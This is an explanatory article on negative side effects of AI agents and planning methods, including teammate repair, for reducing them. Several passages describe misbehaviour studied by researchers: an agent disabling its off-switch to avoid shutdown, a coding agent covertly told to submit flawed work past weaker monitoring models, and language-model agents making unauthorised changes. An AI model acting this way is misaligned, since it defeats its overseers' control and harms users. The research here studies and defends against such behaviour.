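# Reducing an agent's negative side effects with the help of teammates in cooperative planning

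## Negative side effects and what a teammate can do about them

A negative side effect is an undesired change that an agent causes in addition to the effects its users wanted. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot or a program that handles email. AI safety researchers treat negative side effects as a common kind of accident, in which the agent finishes its job but leaves something else worse than before. Most of their work concerns a single agent that has to avoid the damage alone. Many agents work in teams, though, and a teammate may have abilities that the agent causing the damage lacks. Such a teammate, called a complementary agent, might prevent the damage, undo it, or make up for it in some other way. Cooperative planning is the study of how to plan what each member of a team should do, so it is a natural place to include this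 help.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, illustrate the basic problem with a robot that has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. The robot's model of the room includes everything that affects speed but not what a box does to a rug, so the robot takes the quickest route, straight across a rug, and leaves it dirty. Their example has only one robot. If the building also had a cleaning robot with a vacuum, the two could together deliver the box and leave the rug as it was, even though the mover can't clean rugs and the cleaner can't move boxes.

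### How a well-specified task still does damage

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) surveyed the field in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. They found that negative side effects occur when an agent's actions affect aspects of the world that its model and objective leave out. Their first example is a hypothetical self-driving car that its makers have carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules. The car may still drive through puddles without slowing and splash people on the pavement. If it optimises travel time, driving fast through puddles is the correct choice. The task itself is reasonable, since the passenger does want to arrive soon, but the car's model doesn't account for splashing pedestrians.

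The robot vacuum cases are real. In Florida, a vacuum ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. In South Korea, a vacuum caught the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor. She was 52 and lived in Changwon, and paramedics had to free her, according to The Irish Times' *South Korean woman's hair 'eaten' by robot vacuum cleaner*. Removing dirt from floors was a good task in both homes. The Florida case is the clearer example of a negative side effect, because the vacuum was doing exactly its job. The South Korean vacuum mistook hair for dust, so a better sensor might have prevented the accident without any change to the vacuum's task.

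Whether a negative side effect means the objective was wrong depends partly on what "objective" means. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) class side effects as a problem of wrong objective functions. Their example is a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and therefore knocks over a vase in its path. They argue that an objective covering one part of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, and that the designer should have written something closer to "do the task, subject to common-sense constraints". Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that side effects can occur even when the agent's objective agrees with the user's goals. They cite self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the street. Everyone wanted the cars to avoid hitting obstacles, but the cars did not know that they could edge forward and startle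 the birds until engineers added that knowledge. The two accounts are compatible if "objective" means the complete scoring rule in the first and the assigned task in the second.

Language-model agents, in which a model such as GPT or Claude operates software for a user, show the same pattern. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks and compared every change the models made with a list of the changes the user had authorised. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. These figures include deliberately ambiguous requests that the agent should have asked about first, such as a request to forward Alice's email when two emails from Alice fit the description. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal still contained an unauthorised change. The study did not measure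 how much harm these changes did.

### Seven properties

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe side effects by seven properties. The right-hand column below applies each one to the mover and the rug.

| Property | Possible values | The mover and the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From mild to safety-critical | Mild; nobody would withdraw the robot over it |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Reversible, if somebody has a vacuum |
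| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Depends on whether a way around the rug exists |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Common where rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Deterministic if the box always leaves dirt |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | None, if the mover has no sensor for dirt |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or not | The box still arrives |

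An agent may observe a side effect without recognising it as one. For example, it may see the scratch it has made on a wall but not know that anyone minds. A teammate meant to repair the damage must be able to both see the change and recognise it as a side effect, or be told about it.

Reversibility is the property of side effects that matters most for teams. The survey defines a side effect as reversible if the agent or an outside party can reverse or negate its impact. A broken vase is irreversible whatever the agent's skills. Marks on a wall are reversible because they can be painted over, but the agent that made them may need outside help with the painting. Whether a side effect can be reversed therefore depends on who is available as well as on the damage. The mover alone cannot remove the dirt from the rug, but if the cleaner is on the team, it can vacuum the dirt up.

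Researchers had mostly overlooked this possibility. In the 2021 *AI Magazine* version of their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues list ten approaches to side effects. Six target irreversible effects, four apply whether or not effects are reversible, and none specifically targets reversible effects. They add that some of these techniques would handle reversible effects with little or no modification. But a method designed to prevent irreversible damage, such as a broken vase, will tend to treat a dirty rug the same way, by keeping the mover off it. Reversal may also become harder as software agents gain autonomy. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), more autonomous agents take more actions independently and with wider downstream effects, which leaves the people affected less able to reverse or repair a failure.

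A side effect is avoidable if the agent can complete its assigned task without causing it. If every road to the destination has puddles, splashing is unavoidable, and the agent must either accept some of it or give up the trip. In many real cases, the side effect is avoidable, but avoiding it would hurt task performance too much. In the 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues suppose that the mover needs ten times as long to go around the rug, and note that its user may then prefer some dirt on it. In planning, a setting called slack determines how much task performance the agent may give up to avoid side effects.

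A cleaner helps most when the way around the rug is long or missing and the dirt can be removed. The mover can then cross the rug and a teammate can vacuum it, whereas a mover working alone would have to choose between keeping the rug clean and finishing its task quickly, or at all. If the way around is short, the mover should take it, and no one needs to vacuum.

### States, actions and policies

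Most of the planning research on side effects uses one family of models. The simplest member is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four parts:

- a set of states $S$, each a description of the situation, such as where the mover and the box are;
- a set of actions $A$, such as moving one square north;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
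- a reward function $R$, which attaches a score to what happens, for example minus one point for every step until the box arrives.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the history before them. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value of following a policy from a state is the reward now plus the value of wherever the action leads, averaged over the possible outcomes:

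$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Planning means finding the policy with the highest value.

The rug shows how a planner can miss a side effect. Suppose the mover's states list only the positions of the robot and the box. Then a room with a clean rug and the same room with a dirty one are the same state, so the planner cannot rank one above the other. More computing power does not help, because the planner would still find the best route in a model that represents the rug as floor.

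In the 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore define a negative side effect independently of the agent's own model. For a trajectory $\zeta$ (a sequence of states and actions) and an environment $E$, $N(\zeta,E)$ is the probability that the side effect occurs when the agent follows $\zeta$ in $E$. The agent may not know this function. They also call side effects "unmodeled". The survey's definition is broader because it omits this word, and it is more useful for teams. Once somebody has told the robots about the rug, the dirt is no longer unmodeled but is still a side effect, and the robots need to know about it to plan around it or clean it up.

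Teams are usually modelled as a decentralised Markov decision process (Dec-MDP). *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) gives the standard construction. A joint state combines the states of all the agents, a joint action combines one action from each, and the team shares a single reward. A joint policy consists of one policy per agent, and each agent acts on what it can observe itself. A central controller may well have computed the policies beforehand, but it does not direct the agents while they work.

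The number of joint states grows quickly with the number of agents. On a floor of 100 squares, the mover has 100 possible positions, and the mover and cleaner together have 10,000. Recording whether the rug is clean doubles the number of states to 20,000. Ten robots have $100^{10}$ combinations of positions. Planners therefore often assume that each agent's actions change only its own part of the state (transition independence) and that the team's reward is the sum of individual rewards. Rustagi and Saisubramanian note that under both assumptions, the team problem splits into one ordinary MDP per agent. A rug that the mover dirties and the cleaner vacuums doesn't fit transition independence well, since both robots change it.

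### The open question of 2020

In their 2020 survey, last revised in 2021, Saisubramanian and colleagues list teams first among the open questions. They observe that collaborating agents may have complementary skills, so one agent's side effect "may be reversible by another agent". They suggest devising a joint policy that both completes the assigned task and mitigates side effects.

Existing methods for computing joint policies for cooperative agents would not simply carry over, because they dealt with how the *intended* effects of one agent's actions bear on the others. To include side effects, the planner must know what side effects each agent's actions have and how those change the behaviour and rewards of the rest of the team. Feedback is also harder to use, because a person who complains that the rug is dirty is commenting on what the whole team did, and the system has to work out which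 robot caused the dirt. That is easy with one mover, but it is a research problem when a dozen cross the same hall.

Amodei and colleagues had already listed "multi-agent approaches" among their remedies in 2016, but they meant that an agent should understand the other agents around it, humans included, and avoid harming their interests. They reasoned that side effects matter because they harm others, and that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The survey's question extends the role of other agents from those who might be harmed, such as the owner of a rug, to those who can help repair the harm, for instance by cleaning it.

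The question is about reversing side effects, but the suggested joint policy can "mitigate" them without reversing anything, for instance by sending the mover the long way round. The planning methods of the following years mostly mitigated side effects without reversing them.

### Preventing, reversing and compensating

A teammate can prevent the damage from occurring at all. The cleaner might roll up the rug before the mover arrives, or keep out of a side corridor so that the mover can go that way. In the 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues develop a version of the first idea, in which a helper makes small changes to the environment so that the acting agent, which knows nothing of side effects, causes fewer of them. Such changes can remove even side effects that were unavoidable in the original layout. Other side effects occur only when several agents act together. Rustagi and Saisubramanian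 describe warehouse robots that are harmless one at a time but block a narrow corridor for human workers when several carry large shelves through it together. Preventing this requires some of the robots to take another route, which takes no special skill.

Reversal means returning the changed features to their earlier values, as when the cleaner vacuums the rug after the mover crosses it. This requires a more detailed model than prevention does. The planner can prevent the dirt by penalizing the mover for pushing a box over certain squares, without modeling dirt at all. To plan the cleaning, it needs a state that records the rug as dirty until the cleaner vacuums it. The cleaner must also be free and able to reach the rug, and the cleaning must be worth its time. Until the rug is cleaned, the harm remains. Someone who walks across it before then will carry dirt into the next room, where the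 cleaner has no reason to look.

Compensation makes up for a harm without restoring the earlier state exactly. Suppose the box leaves a grease stain that the vacuum cannot lift, and the team has a new rug delivered. The difference hardly matters if the old rug was a hallway mat, but a new rug may not make up for the loss of an heirloom. Whether a remedy counts as reversal or compensation therefore depends on what the owner cares about. A planner that compares states by features such as whether the rug is clean may record a full reversal when the owner considers the new rug a poor substitute.

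*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) defines recovery broadly, as getting from a harmful state to any safe state in which the harm has been remedied as far as possible. That state need not be the one before the accident. In the paper's example, an agent installs a compromised software update that enrols the computer in a network of hijacked machines. The agent could cut the network connection and kill the malicious process, roll back the update, restore the whole system from a backup, or wipe the disk and start afresh. All four may count as recovery, but they leave the user with quite different computers.

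People do not agree on which repair is best. Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of recovery plans, and the annotators generally favoured quick, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones. But when two annotators judged the same pair, their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The plans were written descriptions, and the agent was cleaning up after itself, with no teammate involved. Still, in the cleaner robot example, a team that knows the rug is dirty and has a vacuum may not know which repair the rug's owner would choose.

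## Formal frameworks: how a planner avoids side effects

Before a team can choose between repairs, its planner needs a way to represent that a dirty rug is worse than a clean one. Some methods subtract a general penalty for changing the environment, which requires no knowledge of rugs. Others ask the user which changes are acceptable, or learn this from the user's feedback. More recent methods account for how much a change harms the other people and machines in the same environment. Nearly all of these methods plan for a single agent. They matter to a team because each one implies a penalty for the dirty rug, but in most of them that penalty stays the same when there is a cleaner in the next room.

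### Choosing a baseline

A general penalty measures how far the agent has moved the world from some reference state, the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at time $t$ as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the deviation from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. This weight separates side effects from intended effects. A moderate penalty makes an agent walk around a vase if walking through it would save only a second, but doesn't stop an agent from breaking eggs if it gets a large reward for making an omelette. A strict ban on irreversible changes would prevent the agent from making the omelette, however large the reward.

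The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This works if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent has to reach a goal square. The agent needs the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. The customer eating the sushi is an irreversible change, so a penalty measured from the starting state penalises the agent for it. Agents trained with this baseline and either of the two most refined deviation measures took the dish off the belt and scored 0, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. A mover planning this way would be penalised for irreversible changes that the cleaner made, and would have a reason to get in the cleaner's way.

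The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalized for it. However, this baseline can create an offsetting incentive, which leads the agent to undo the intended result of its task.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in only its latest step. The agent is therefore penalized for each change once, when it makes the change. But comparing only the immediate states can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken in the baseline too. To catch this, the planner can simulate both branches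 forward with the agent doing nothing and compare them later, when the vase has broken in only one. Turner and colleagues compared the branches at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues summed the comparison over all later moments, giving distant ones less weight.

Even the stepwise baseline depends on "doing nothing" being harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline for a car, but nobody has a way to define such a default for every task.

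### Measuring the deviation

Once the baseline is fixed, the planner must measure the distance from it. One candidate measure is how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it cannot, and in a discounted version it shrinks with the number of steps. The penalty is one minus the reachability of the baseline state. Any irreversible change therefore brings the maximum penalty, so after breaking one vase, the agent incurs no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine others. Krakovna and colleagues tested this penalty with a box that the agent had to push out of its way, either sideways or down into a corner where no one could get it out. Both pushes were irreversible for the agent and received the same penalty, so the agent took the shorter path and left the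 box stuck in the corner.

Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over all states $s$ in the state space $S$:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Suppose the mover can stand on 100 squares and the rug is either clean or dirty, which makes 200 states. While the rug is clean, the mover can reach all of them. Once the rug is dirty, a mover without a vacuum can't reach the 100 clean-rug states, so the penalty is 100/200, or 0.5. With two rugs there are 400 states. The penalty is 0.5 for dirtying one rug and 0.75 for dirtying both, so the second dirty rug adds 0.25. If the mover had its own vacuum, the undiscounted penalty would be zero because it could still reach every state.

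A cleaner next door does not lower the 0.5, because the formula counts only states that the mover can bring about. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues point out in *Be Considerate* (2022) that all the deviation measures Krakovna's group described depend on the agent's own ability to reach states. The planner could include the cleaner in its model of how the room changes by itself, as it would a timer. The clean-rug states would then be reachable again, and the dirt would carry no penalty, however long the cleaning took.

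In the small test worlds, an agent using relative reachability avoided the corner with every baseline, and with the stepwise baseline it also left the sushi alone. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. The exact formula needs the reachability of every state from every other, which means 40,000 pairs for the 200 states above and 400 million for the 20,000 joint states of a mover, a cleaner and a rug. The formula also weighs all states equally, although people care far more about some than about others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback.

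Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. They start from the way designers actually work: they write a reward function, watch what goes wrong and correct it. An agent that has broken expensive equipment in the meantime can't do well under the corrected function. The agent should therefore keep its ability to pursue other reward functions, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to pursue the correct one. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$. For each, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could still collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The agent then optimises

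$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

For example, one auxiliary function might reward a clean rug and another might reward standing by the window. If the mover does nothing, 10 points remain attainable under each. If it pushes the box onto the rug, 2 points remain attainable under the first and 10 under the second. The change is 8 out of 20, or 0.4, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the mover's penalty for the push is 0.27.

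Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary functions at random, without trying to make them resemble anything people want. They normally used 30 at a time, but found that as few as five were enough to make the agent avoid side effects. They tested the method in five small grid worlds, involving a crate that could get stuck in a corner, a person in the way, an off-switch, a vase on a belt and a moving pallet. A planning agent with a perfect model and the full method behaved as intended in all five. Relative reachability, with an inaction baseline, failed in two, and an ordinary learner with no penalty failed in three. Each world had only a handful of squares, so the results show that the incentives work as designed but give little evidence of how the method would scale.

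The formula takes absolute values, so it penalises the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. This is meant to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent about to be shut down can keep its abilities by disabling the switch, which is a gain compared with shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also impede desirable changes. For instance, the formula would penalise a mover for unlocking a cupboard and so gaining the use of a vacuum.

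A third version, which Krakovna, Orseau, Ngo, Martic and Legg proposed in 2020, rewards the agent for remaining able to do later tasks. In the restatement by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, its simplest form adds to the task reward, at each step before the end,

$$\beta(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s')$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $V_i^*(s')$ is the value of the new state $s'$ for an agent that sets out to do that task. The factor $1-\gamma$ stands for the chance that the agent stops its current task now and switches to a future one. At the end of the task the switch is certain, so the factor disappears. If one future task in five is to photograph the room with a clean rug, a mover that leaves the rug permanently dirty gives up $0.2\beta$ at the end. A version with a baseline also caps the credit, so that the agent earns nothing for making future tasks easier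 than they would have been. The planner needs a believable list of future tasks, and they are the mover's own tasks, done with the mover's own abilities.

### Setting the penalty to a target rate

With all of these penalties, the designer has to guess the weight. Side effects return if it is too small, and the agent stops working if it is too large. With attainable utility, the agent can collect nothing more under any auxiliary function once it reaches its goal and the episode ends, so the fraction in the formula is 1 and the reward for finishing is $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, finishing is worse than doing nothing, and the agents in Turner and colleagues' experiments never finished.

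Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent works. They replace the auxiliary value functions with scores $q_i(s,a)$ from any set of overseers, such as small language models that each rate a proposed action. The penalty $\Delta(s,a)$ is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for action $a$ and its score for a safe default action $a_0$. The agent takes the action with the highest $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is. Someone then observes the loss $\ell_t$, between 0 for a harmless step and 1 for a violation, and the weight changes:

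$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The user picks the target rate $\alpha$. With a target of 5% and a step size $\eta$ of 0.3, a violation raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless steps to cancel one violation, so the weight balances out at one violation in every 20 steps, which is the 5% target.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. The average loss so far equals $\alpha$ plus the total change in the weight divided by $\eta$ times the number of steps. The weight cannot grow without limit, because above some threshold $\bar\lambda$ the agent always takes the default action, which causes no loss, and the weight falls again. Hence after steps $0$ to $t$

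$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}$$

for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. The second term can be large early on. With a threshold of 3, a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.3, it is 11 percentage points after 100 steps and about 1 after 1,000.

Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. A coding agent sometimes had covert instructions to do flawed work, and weaker models reviewed its proposals. With a 5% target, flawed work got through in 5.0% of cases, and across targets from 1% to 25%, the rate stayed within 4 percentage points of the target. The agent solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12.0% if it always took the safe default and 29.0% with no oversight, but in that last case 55.0% of the accepted work was flawed. In a text-adventure game with ethical choices, a 15% target reduced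 violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

The bound requires a default action that never does harm, which the car on the winding road doesn't have. It also requires overseers who give every other action a different score from the default, since no weight can deter an action with a penalty of zero. The bound limits only an average, so a mover with a 5% target may dirty the rug on one delivery in twenty indefinitely. Overman and Bayati say that the method suits rare catastrophes poorly.

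### Locked features and questions to the user

Penalising every change also discourages changes that the user would welcome or not notice. Asking the user avoids this, and Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed a way to do so in 2018 for agents that know which features of the environment their actions change but not which changes people mind. As Saisubramanian and colleagues summarise the procedure in their 2022 paper, the agent first treats every feature it is unsure about as locked and looks for a policy that finishes the task without altering any of them. If it finds one, it carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user which features it may alter and plans again with the answers.

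Users have limited patience, so the agent asks about only a few features. It chooses them by minimax regret, meaning it picks the questions that make its worst possible regret smallest. Regret is the difference between the agent's result and the best result it could have got had it known all the answers. Suppose the mover can deliver the box in 10 minutes by crossing the rug or in 40 by shifting a heavy plant, a failed delivery counts as 60 minutes, and the mover may ask one question. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the owner refuses when shifting the plant would have been fine, a regret of 60 − 40 = 20 minutes. If it asks about the plant, the worst case is that the owner refuses when crossing the rug would have been fine, a regret of 60 − 10 = 50 minutes, so the mover asks about the rug.

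In 2020 the same researchers extended the method to detect when no acceptable policy exists, in which case the agent stops. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this unsuitable when people expect the agent to finish the job and keep unavoidable damage low. Krakovna and colleagues object that the approach relies on a ready-made list of features. For example, a mover whose model leaves out the state of the rug won't ask about it.

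Asking whether a feature may change also doesn't allow a conditional answer. An owner may be happy for the mover to dirty the rug as long as someone vacuums it before six. Answering yes lets the mover dirty the rug even if nobody cleans it, while answering no rules out the short route even when a cleaner is available.

### Lexicographic planning with slack

Users often want the task done well and side effects kept as low as that allows. A lexicographic ordering expresses this preference. The planner optimises the task first, then minimises side effects among the policies whose task performance is within a slack $\delta$ of optimal. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) applied this idea to side effects in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, and their 2022 paper develops it in full. They prefer it to a weighted sum because task reward and damage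 often come in different units, such as minutes and the cost of cleaning a rug, and because the slack limits how much task performance can drop.

The test case is again a car that drives through puddles. Moving one square has a cost of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle brings a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. On a ten-square trip with three puddles, one of them next to a pedestrian, the fastest policy has a cost of 10 and splashes at all three. With a slack of 3, the car can slow down at every puddle. With a slack of 2, it does best to slow down at the puddle next to the pedestrian and at one other, which leaves a penalty of 5.

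The planner enforces the slack by removing actions. Let $Q_1(s,a)$ be the task value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally for the task afterwards. When the planner turns to side effects, it may use only the actions

$$A_2(s) = \{a \in A : \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le \eta\}, \qquad \eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

Here $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$ is the loss allowed at a single step. If the agent loses $\eta$ at every step forever, with later losses discounted by $\gamma$ per step, the total is $\eta/(1-\gamma) = \delta$. The rule therefore keeps the total loss within the slack, but it is strict. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a slack of 3, the car may lose only 0.15 per step, while slowing down for a puddle costs 1. The rule forbids slowing down until the slack reaches 20, twice the cost of the whole trip. To use the slack at the few places where it helps most, a planner has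 to limit the total loss over the trip instead, which is a harder problem to solve.

The agent doesn't know the penalties at first. In the 2022 paper, it learns them from feedback, and Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds. A person can state the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions, approve or reject actions, correct the agent while it works, or demonstrate the task. The agent can also explore in a simulator. A statistical model then predicts penalties for situations the feedback didn't cover, and the agent plans again with the predicted penalties as its second objective.

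They tested these forms of feedback on 15-by-15 grids, with the car and with a robot pushing a box over surfaces it could damage. Corrections needed the least feedback. Exact penalties and strict approval also greatly reduced the damage after about 500 answers. When the approver rejected only severe damage, the agent did not learn about mild damage. Demonstrations were unreliable because they gave the agent no information about places the demonstrator never visited. The box-pushing robot learned less well when its state did not include the type of surface, because it could not link the negative feedback to the surface.

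With the penalties known, a short algorithm finds the slack:

1. Find the best task value from the starting state.
2. Remove every action that causes a side effect and find the best task value again.
3. Return the difference between the two, or infinity if the agent can no longer finish the task.

Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that this is the smallest slack that lets the agent complete the task without any side effects, if they are avoidable. If they are unavoidable, the algorithm returns infinity and the user has to choose the slack. For their experiments on unavoidable side effects, they chose 15% of the expected task cost, because avoidable ones had usually needed no more than that. The algorithm also doesn't account for diminishing returns, so it returns the full slack even if half would prevent nearly all the damage.

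The method can penalize only damage that it can attribute to a single action in a single state. If the harm comes from a whole sequence of actions, such as ten crossings that together wear through the rug, the method can't assign the penalty to any one of them. The penalty also applies as soon as the mover pushes the box onto the rug, and vacuuming an hour later doesn't reduce it. Replanning can't help much if the whole floor is rug, so the researchers turn to environment shaping, in which a helper changes the room.

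### Counting the effects on other agents

The penalties for deviation measure what the acting agent can still do, so they miss some harms to others. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still reach it, but a shorter robot can't. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines side effects by how they affect other agents in the same environment.

They work in classical symbolic planning, where a state is a list of true facts. An action has preconditions and a list of facts that it makes true or false, and a plan is a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They distinguish three kinds of side effect:

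- A fluent side effect is any fact that the plan changes although the goal did not ask for it. ("Fluent" is the field's word for a fact that can change.)
- A goal side effect occurs when another agent could reach some goal before the plan and cannot reach it afterwards.
- A policy side effect occurs when another agent's particular way of reaching a goal no longer works, even if some other way exists.

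In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't walk on oil. A beaver wants to reach a tree or a pile of wood, and a raccoon wants to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the animals can't reach any of the three. The truck can clean up to three squares, and with a better plan it cleans behind itself so that the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain. That plan has one goal side effect, because the beaver still can't reach the wood. It has two policy side effects, because the raccoon's usual path is also blocked and the raccoon has to find another.

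Klassen and colleagues compute such plans by rewriting the problem so that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve it. For fluent side effects, the new problem adds an "end" action that the planner can use only once it has reached the goal. The planner must then check off every fact, adding 1 to the plan's cost for each fact that has changed, so the lowest-cost complete plan has the fewest side effects. For goal side effects, the planner saves a copy of the final state and lets each of the other agents try for its goal from there, resetting the state after each attempt. Each goal that nobody reaches adds its weight to the cost, and this weight can represent the probability that an agent will want that goal.

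In the truck example, an ordinary plan blocked three goals and the goal-preserving plan blocked one. Minimising changed facts reduced the number of changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals, so counting changes was a poor guide to harm. Preserving goals raised planning time from half a second to 38 seconds, because the planner in effect solves the animals' problems as well as its own. Irrelevant objects also slow the method. In a storage problem, tripling the number of objects that weren't agents raised the time to rewrite the problem from 0.9 to about 50 seconds. The method also looks only one goal ahead and assumes that the other agents wait until the truck has finished.

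Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, a group that includes two of the same researchers, brought the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error. The other agents again act afterwards, following fixed policies. The acting agent gets its own task reward as usual, and when it finishes in state $s'$ its reward is

$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

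Each $V$ is a value function that another agent may have, which gives the total reward that agent can expect from a given state. $P(V)$ is the probability of that value function. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much weight the agent gives its own reward relative to the other agents' values. The designer can replace the average with the worst-off agent's value. Another option is to cap each value at its starting level, so that the agent gets no reward for helping others but is still penalized for harming them.

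The agent's behavior depends strongly on the coefficients. In one test world, agents needed a shared key to enter a factory. With $\alpha_2 = 0$, the first agent kept the key, while a small positive coefficient made it put the key back with almost no loss of reward. With a high coefficient, it also hauled materials for the second agent, which lowered their average reward because the first agent lost more than the second gained. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also note that a wrong guess about what others value can cause harm, that different agents' rewards may not be on the same scale, and that in some settings the acting agent may avoid finishing because it is penalized for harm only at the end. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the reward to cases where the harm lies in what others believe, so that a robot puts the dishes back in the cupboard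 where a person expects them.

### A mess that another agent can clean

Suppose the mover can cross the rug or take 4 extra steps to go round it, and a cleaner whose goal is a clean rug needs 3 steps to vacuum it. Under Klassen and colleagues' count of goal side effects, crossing has no side effect because the cleaner can still get the rug clean, and this would be true even if vacuuming took 300 steps. If the goal instead belongs to an owner who has no vacuum, the dirt counts at full weight, even with the cleaner standing beside the rug. The definition lets each agent use only its own actions, so the owner's goal becomes unreachable. Under the count of policy side effects, crossing has a side effect only if the cleaner's fixed policy doesn't include vacuuming dirty rugs.

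Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' reward includes a penalty for the cleaner's work. If each robot loses 1 point per step and both coefficients are 1, crossing saves the mover 4 points and makes the cleaner lose 3, so the mover crosses. If vacuuming took 6 steps, the mover would go round. This comparison is right for a team that shares its losses.

Their kitchen experiments show the same difference in practice. One agent cooks and leaves, and then another cooks. The table gives the first agent's extra steps and then the second's, compared with what each would need if it started in the original kitchen and ignored the other. A negative number means the second agent saved steps.

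| Task | First agent considers only its own task | First agent considers its own future tasks | First agent considers the next agent's returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: close the fridge or the food spoils | 0, second agent blocked | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next agent has an allergy | 0, second agent blocked | 1, second agent blocked | 2, 0 |
| Salt: put the shaker back on a shelf | 0, second agent blocked | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
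| Cookies: the next agent needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salt task, a tall agent that considers only its own future tasks puts the shaker on the top shelf. The shorter agent can still get it with one extra step, so a reachability test would not detect a problem. If the tall agent also considers the shorter agent's returns, which fall by 1, it chooses a lower shelf. In the peanut task, the first agent spends two steps disinfecting the kitchen for the allergic cook.

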